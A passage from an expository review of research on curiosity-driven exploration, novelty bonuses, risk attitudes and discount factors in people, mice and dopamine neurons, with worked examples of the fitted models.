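In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a larger maze with 58 images, three goals and its own version of the noisy television. Six images formed the path and two were traps. At the fourth image on the path, one button led at random to one of the other 50 images, none of which led to a goal. From any of those 50, one button always led back to the path, and the other two led to another random image.

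The researchers told participants that the three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and asked them to reach a goal five times. Everyone reached the same goal each time, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The value of this goal varied at random between participants. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found 2 francs, 19 found 3 and 17 found 4. Those who found 2 francs had good reason to keep looking, since 4 francs was the best reward available.

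During their first search for a goal, participants gradually spent less time in the traps and more among the random images. On later rounds, those who had found less money searched for longer and spent a larger share of their time among the random images. The 2-franc group searched for about as long on the fifth round as on the second. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random images, although they had nothing to gain there.

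When asked to draw a map afterwards, 30 of the 57 participants drew the entire route from the traps to the last image before the goal, and at least 75% drew each link in it, so they weren't simply lost. Some even drew a correct link from the fourth image to one of the random images without ever having made that move.

The researchers had recruited 63 people but left out two who didn't finish and four who took more than three times their group's average number of steps, which they regarded as a sign of inattention. Three of those four were in the 4-franc group. If any of them were exploring out of interest, the published results understate how much people over-explore.

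Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four models that differed only in their intrinsic reward, which was novelty, surprise, information gain or nothing. They fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. Novelty explained the choices best in all three groups, and information gain came second. The novelty model also came closest to reproducing 43 statistics of people's behaviour. It predicted just over 40% of individual choices on the first round and over 60% on the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

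The definition of novelty helps to explain why the attraction lasted. The reward for seeing an image was −log p, where p was roughly the share of the person's steps so far spent on that image. If a person spends half of their steps evenly across 50 images, each image has a p of 1% and a reward of about 4.6 (using natural logarithms), however long the person continues. An image that takes up 20% of the steps has a reward of 1.6. A count-based bonus or a reward for information gain would have faded with repeated viewing.

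The evidence for novelty is stronger here than in the earlier maze, because seeking novelty and seeking what was useful led to different choices. But the model has 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a summary of the data that may not match what happens in people's minds. They also let the weights on novelty and money differ between the three groups, so the model doesn't explain why people who hoped for more money explored more. Participants gave up only time by exploring, and the researchers compare this exploration to endless scrolling on social media.

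Other experiments have found that surprise, information gain or learning progress describes people's exploration better than novelty does. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) suggest a reason for the disagreement. In their simulations, the best intrinsic reward depended on the environment and the goal of exploration. Information gain was usually best for discovering every state and for building an accurate model, and novelty was best for visiting all states evenly. A combination of the two did nearly as well as possible on every measure. People may therefore rely on different rewards in different experiments, or on a mixture that researchers would miss if they compared only single rewards.

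### A taste for novelty or a plan?

*Distinct motivations to seek out information in healthy individuals and problem gamblers* (Cogliati Dezza, Noel and colleagues, 2021) compared 40 problem gamblers with 22 people who hadn't gambled in the past year. Participants played 162 short card games, each with three decks. The researchers dictated the first six draws. In half of the games, these were four cards from one deck, two from another and none from the third. Participants then had one to six free draws to collect points.

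The fitted model added two terms to the reward that a person expected from a deck:

value = expected reward + k × cards already seen from this deck + ν if none seen

The table gives the average fitted parameters for each group, and what they imply for a deck the person had seen four times.

| Group | Novelty bonus ν for an unseen deck | k | Bonus for a deck seen four times (4k) |
|---|---|---|---|
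| Controls | 12.4 points | 0.43 | 1.7 points |
| Problem gamblers | 5.6 points | 1.38 | 5.5 points |

The two bonuses nearly cancel for the gamblers. This matches their behaviour on the first free draw, when they chose the unseen deck and the most familiar one about equally often, while the controls preferred the unseen deck. Both groups earned similar amounts, so neither approach was a mistake in this game. The finding is surprising because, as Wittmann and colleagues note, researchers usually associate gambling with more novelty seeking. The difference in ν was only just statistically significant, and the study can't show whether it came before or after the gambling problem.

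It is also unclear whether ν measures a taste for novelty. In Wittmann and colleagues' experiment, an unfamiliar picture offered no more information than a familiar one. Here, participants knew least about unseen decks, and what they learned from one could help them on later draws. The model has no term for planning, so a person who planned ahead would appear to have a novelty bonus.

For example, suppose an unseen deck always pays either 20 or 60 points, with equal probability, and the known deck always pays K. With six draws left, keeping to the known deck is worth 6K. Trying the unseen deck first and then staying with the better one is worth

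40 + 5 × (½ × 60 + ½ × K) = 190 + 2.5K

The two are equal when K is about 54, so a planner with no interest in novelty would try the unseen deck even if the known one gave up to about 14 points more than the unseen deck's average of 40. Fitting a model without planning to these choices would produce a novelty bonus of about 14 points, similar to what Cogliati Dezza and colleagues found for the controls. The apparent bonus would fall to 7 points with two draws left and to zero with one. There is no reason to expect a real taste for novelty to shrink in this way, so researchers could distinguish it from planning by telling people how many draws remain.

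Xiang and Gershman found the same ambiguity between an intrinsic reward for improvement and planning for future competence. A fitted bonus can predict choices well, but this doesn't show that people want novelty for its own sake. The 4-franc group's remaining exploration is harder to explain as planning, because those participants knew that no better goal existed. Xu and colleagues also found that their participants relied mostly on learned habits and rarely used their knowledge of the maze to plan.

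### Mice and a new object

A new object may be useful or dangerous to a wild animal, so the animal's response depends on its attitudes to both novelty and risk. Akiti and colleagues filmed mice in a familiar arena after placing a new object near one corner. All the mice first approached cautiously, keeping their tails behind them. Some later approached in a more relaxed way, with their tails exposed.

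Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, sorted 26 of these mice into three groups:

| Group | Mice | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Became confident, investigated the object intensively, then visited less |
| Intermediate | 5 | Became confident and kept up a steady level of interest |
| Timid | 9 | Never became confident, and eventually visited less often |

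The model represents each mouse as an agent that chooses between staying in a safe "nest" and visiting the object, either cautiously or confidently. The arena contained no predator, but the agent assigns some probability to being detected by one. A cautious visit gives it a better chance of escape if detected, while a confident visit lets it learn more.

The model mouse visits the object for a novelty bonus that can run out. It starts with a pool of bonus and takes a fixed share of what remains at each step beside the object. The share is about 11% smaller on a cautious visit. The pool also refills by a fixed amount per step, as if the mouse were forgetting or expected the object to change. This refilling explains why even timid mice keep coming back.

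The reason to leave is a *hazard*, the believed chance of detection, which grows with the length of the visit:

hazard after t steps = previous hazard + (1 − previous hazard) × θₜ

Here θₜ is the additional chance of detection at step t. If θ is 0.25 at step 2 and 0.2 at step 3, the hazard rises from 0.25 to 0.4. Returning to the nest resets the hazard to zero. The mouse doesn't know the θs, but each visit without an attack lowers its estimates of them.

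The estimates fall faster when the mouse is less certain to begin with. If two mice start with an estimate of 0.25, one might be only as certain as if it had seen 1 detection in 4 visits, and the other as certain as if it had seen 25 in 100. After ten safe visits, the first mouse's estimate is 1/14, or about 0.07, and the second's is 25/110, or about 0.23. In Shen and Dayan's fits, brave mice resembled the first mouse and timid mice resembled the second.

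The model mouse also has a risk attitude, modeled as a nested CVaR, and a smaller α makes it more cautious. It plans at most five steps ahead, enough to cover one complete visit. The model's equations include a discount factor, but it is not one of the nine parameters that Shen and Dayan fitted to each mouse, so the fits don't show whether some mice were more patient than others.

In the model, timid mice get stuck because they make only short visits, which teach them little about the danger of longer ones, and they lose interest before they lose their fear. They then stay in the nest for long periods and gather even less evidence. The caterpillar that never looks at the bush is in the same trap, but the mouse can escape because its bonus refills. The model predicts that even the most timid mice would eventually become confident, but the experiment ended too soon to test this.

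### Fearful beliefs or aversion to risk

Timid mice had lower fitted values of α, which would suggest they were more averse to risk. But Shen and Dayan couldn't separate risk aversion from pessimistic beliefs, because both can produce the same behavior. Suppose a mouse believes it has a 10% chance of being killed and considers only the worst half of outcomes (α = 0.5). Death makes up a fifth of that half, so the mouse acts the same as a risk-neutral mouse that believes the chance is 20%.

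Shen and Dayan's model fitted the behaviour equally well when they treated every mouse as risk-neutral and let only the beliefs vary. It fitted less well when they gave all the mice the same beliefs and let only the risk parameter α vary. Different beliefs were therefore enough to explain the differences between the mice, so this experiment provides no separate evidence that any of them were risk-averse.

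Shen and Dayan also simulated mice with known parameters and fitted the model to the simulated behaviour. Consistent with the earlier result, the averages of the fits recovered the bonus pool's size and refill rate well, but not α or most of the beliefs about danger.

The model also gave an odd result for nine other mice, which already knew the object but encountered it in a new setting. Eight of them behaved like brave mice. In their fits, belief in danger was weaker, as expected, but α was also higher than in the fits for the brave mice in the main experiment. If risk attitude is a stable trait, having seen an object before shouldn't change it. The fitting procedure may have attributed some of the change in belief to α.

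Akiti and colleagues also found that mice became braver after losing the dopamine neurons that connect to the tail of the striatum. This shows that those neurons matter for caution, but not which parameter they affect. Shen and Dayan suggest that the neurons might influence the believed hazard or how bad an encounter with a threat would be.

The two kinds of caution should eventually lead to different behavior, because evidence can correct a pessimistic belief, whereas risk aversion continues to affect choices after the animal has learned the true odds. Shen and Dayan therefore suggest testing animals in a series of environments. Even this wouldn't distinguish the two kinds of caution in a completely safe arena, because risk aversion has no effect once a mouse knows that there is no danger.

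### Discount factors in the dopamine system

Dopamine neurons give a more direct view of discounting, because their activity resembles a prediction error, and the formula for a prediction error contains γ. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) examined a circuit in which neurons in part of the striatum influence the dopamine neurons that project back to them. When researchers stimulated the striatal neurons, the dopamine response followed

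γ × present value − previous value

with γ below 1. The clearest sign came from long stimulation. If the value stays constant at V, the formula gives −(1 − γ)V, a small negative number that doubles when V doubles. With γ = 0.9, for example, it is −1 for a value of 10 and −2 for a value of 20. With γ = 1 it would be zero. The dopamine response did settle at a negative level, and the level was lower when the stimulation was faster.

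The brain doesn't seem to have a single γ, though. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) reports that dopamine signals in rats discounted future rewards most steeply in the dorsolateral striatum, less steeply in the dorsomedial striatum and least steeply in the ventral striatum. The regions with steeper discounting also averaged past rewards over a shorter period. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* (2020) reports a similar pattern in monkeys. The activity of one example neuron, deep in the midbrain, fitted a γ of 0.66, or an effective horizon of about three steps. Another neuron, higher up and further to the side, fitted a γ of 0, so it responded only to the immediate reward.

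Several discount factors could help an animal that has to time both quick movements and long searches for food. They could also produce hyperbolic discounting, as in Fedus and colleagues' artificial agent. Ten years earlier, *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) proposed a similar model of the brain, in which many small agents each discount exponentially at their own rate.

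If animals work this way, a single fitted γ depends on the delays in the experiment. Suppose half of an animal's small agents have a γ of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. A reward one step away has an average weight of 0.7, so a researcher who uses one-step delays would estimate γ at 0.7. A reward ten steps away has an average weight of about 0.17, so with ten-step delays the researcher would estimate γ at 0.84 and conclude that the animal had become more patient, although nothing in it had changed.

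These recordings show which time horizons are available to the brain, but not how it combines them when it makes a choice. An animal might also use different horizons for different decisions.

### Spread, noise and preference

Dopamine may also carry information about risk. Shen and Dayan cite work by Dabney and others that links the uneven responses of dopamine neurons to methods for learning a whole distribution of rewards. Neurons could represent a distribution by learning at different rates from good and bad surprises. If rewards of 100 and 0 are equally likely, a neuron that learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones will settle on an estimate near 75, and one with the opposite bias will settle near 25. Many neurons with different biases would together represent the spread of the rewards. An animal would need something like this to be sensitive to risk, but it could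 represent the spread and still choose by the average reward.

*A Competition of Critics in Human Decision-Making* (2021) applies a related idea to human choices. Its model keeps an upper and a lower estimate for each option. One pair of settings makes the learner risk-seeking and another risk-averse. The settings also determine how decisive it is. A decisive learner picks the option with the highest midpoint between the two estimates, while a deliberative one also tries options whose range overlaps with that of the best option.

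A deliberative learner may often choose options with highly variable rewards over a reliable one that yields slightly more. In the model, this is a preference, though it looks like exploration to an observer. Similarly, risk-seeking agents keep tossing a coin they know is fair. Researchers who fit such a person's choices with only a novelty bonus could mistake an attraction to variable rewards for curiosity.

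### Needs and goals

All the models so far treat γ and the attitude to risk as settings of the agent. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, both can result partly from the body's needs. Reward is again a fall in drive (D), the body's level of need.

Without discounting, an animal that maximised this reward wouldn't care how long it stayed hungry. If its drive is 10 and a meal removes it completely, the meal is worth 10 whether it comes now or in 100 steps. With γ at 0.99, the meal is worth 10 now and only 3.7 later. More generally, the discounted return is

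Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change its initial drive D₀, so if γ is below 1, maximising reward is the same as keeping the discounted total of later drives as low as possible. Discounting makes a short-lived need better than a long one. The derivation doesn't fix the value of γ, except that it must be below 1.

An animal is risk-averse if its drive rises faster and faster as a shortage grows. Suppose drive is the square of the shortage and an animal is 10 units short of food. A guaranteed 5 units lower its drive from 100 to 25, for a reward of 75. An even chance of 10 units or nothing gives a reward of 100 or 0, which averages 50. The animal would accept as little as about 2.9 guaranteed units instead of the gamble.

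If the animal were 100 units short, the same two options would be worth 975 and 950, and it would be almost risk-neutral. A researcher who fitted a fixed risk coefficient to the animal's choices would therefore get different estimates depending on its last meal. These calculations show that needs could produce discounting and risk aversion, but not that they do so in animals.

Needs also change which rewards an animal prefers. In *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024), an agent learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food or water, and weights these values by its current needs. Suppose one path has a food value of 8 and a water value of 1, and another has a food value of 2 and a water value of 7. When the agent becomes thirsty instead of hungry, it can switch paths immediately, without learning anything new. This could explain why Barto's rats slowed down as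 soon as they had eaten. The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons respond more to errors in predicting some types of reward than others.

People can turn an arbitrary goal into a reward. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed an experiment in which 800 people learned to choose between pairs of symbols. In one pair, the worse symbol gave 10 points a quarter of the time, for an average of 2.5. In another, the better symbol gave 1 point three quarters of the time, for an average of 0.75. When people later had to choose between these two symbols, they picked the more valuable one only 42% of the time.

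One explanation is that people rescale each outcome to the range of outcomes available, so that 1 point out of a possible 1 feels as good as 10 out of a possible 10. Molinaro and Collins propose that people instead combine the points with an intrinsic reward for reaching their goal, which was to get the best available outcome:

reward = ω × (1 if the goal is reached, otherwise 0) + (1 − ω) × points

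The fitted ω averaged 0.56. If 10 points count as 1 on the same scale as the goal, the symbol that averaged 2.5 points has a value of about 0.25 and the other about 0.45, which reproduces people's mistake. Rescaling makes a similar prediction, with values of 0.25 and 0.75. Choices between these two symbols can't distinguish the explanations, so Molinaro and Collins designed a new experiment in which the explanations predicted different choices. The goal-based model described people's choices better in both that experiment and a repeat with new participants.
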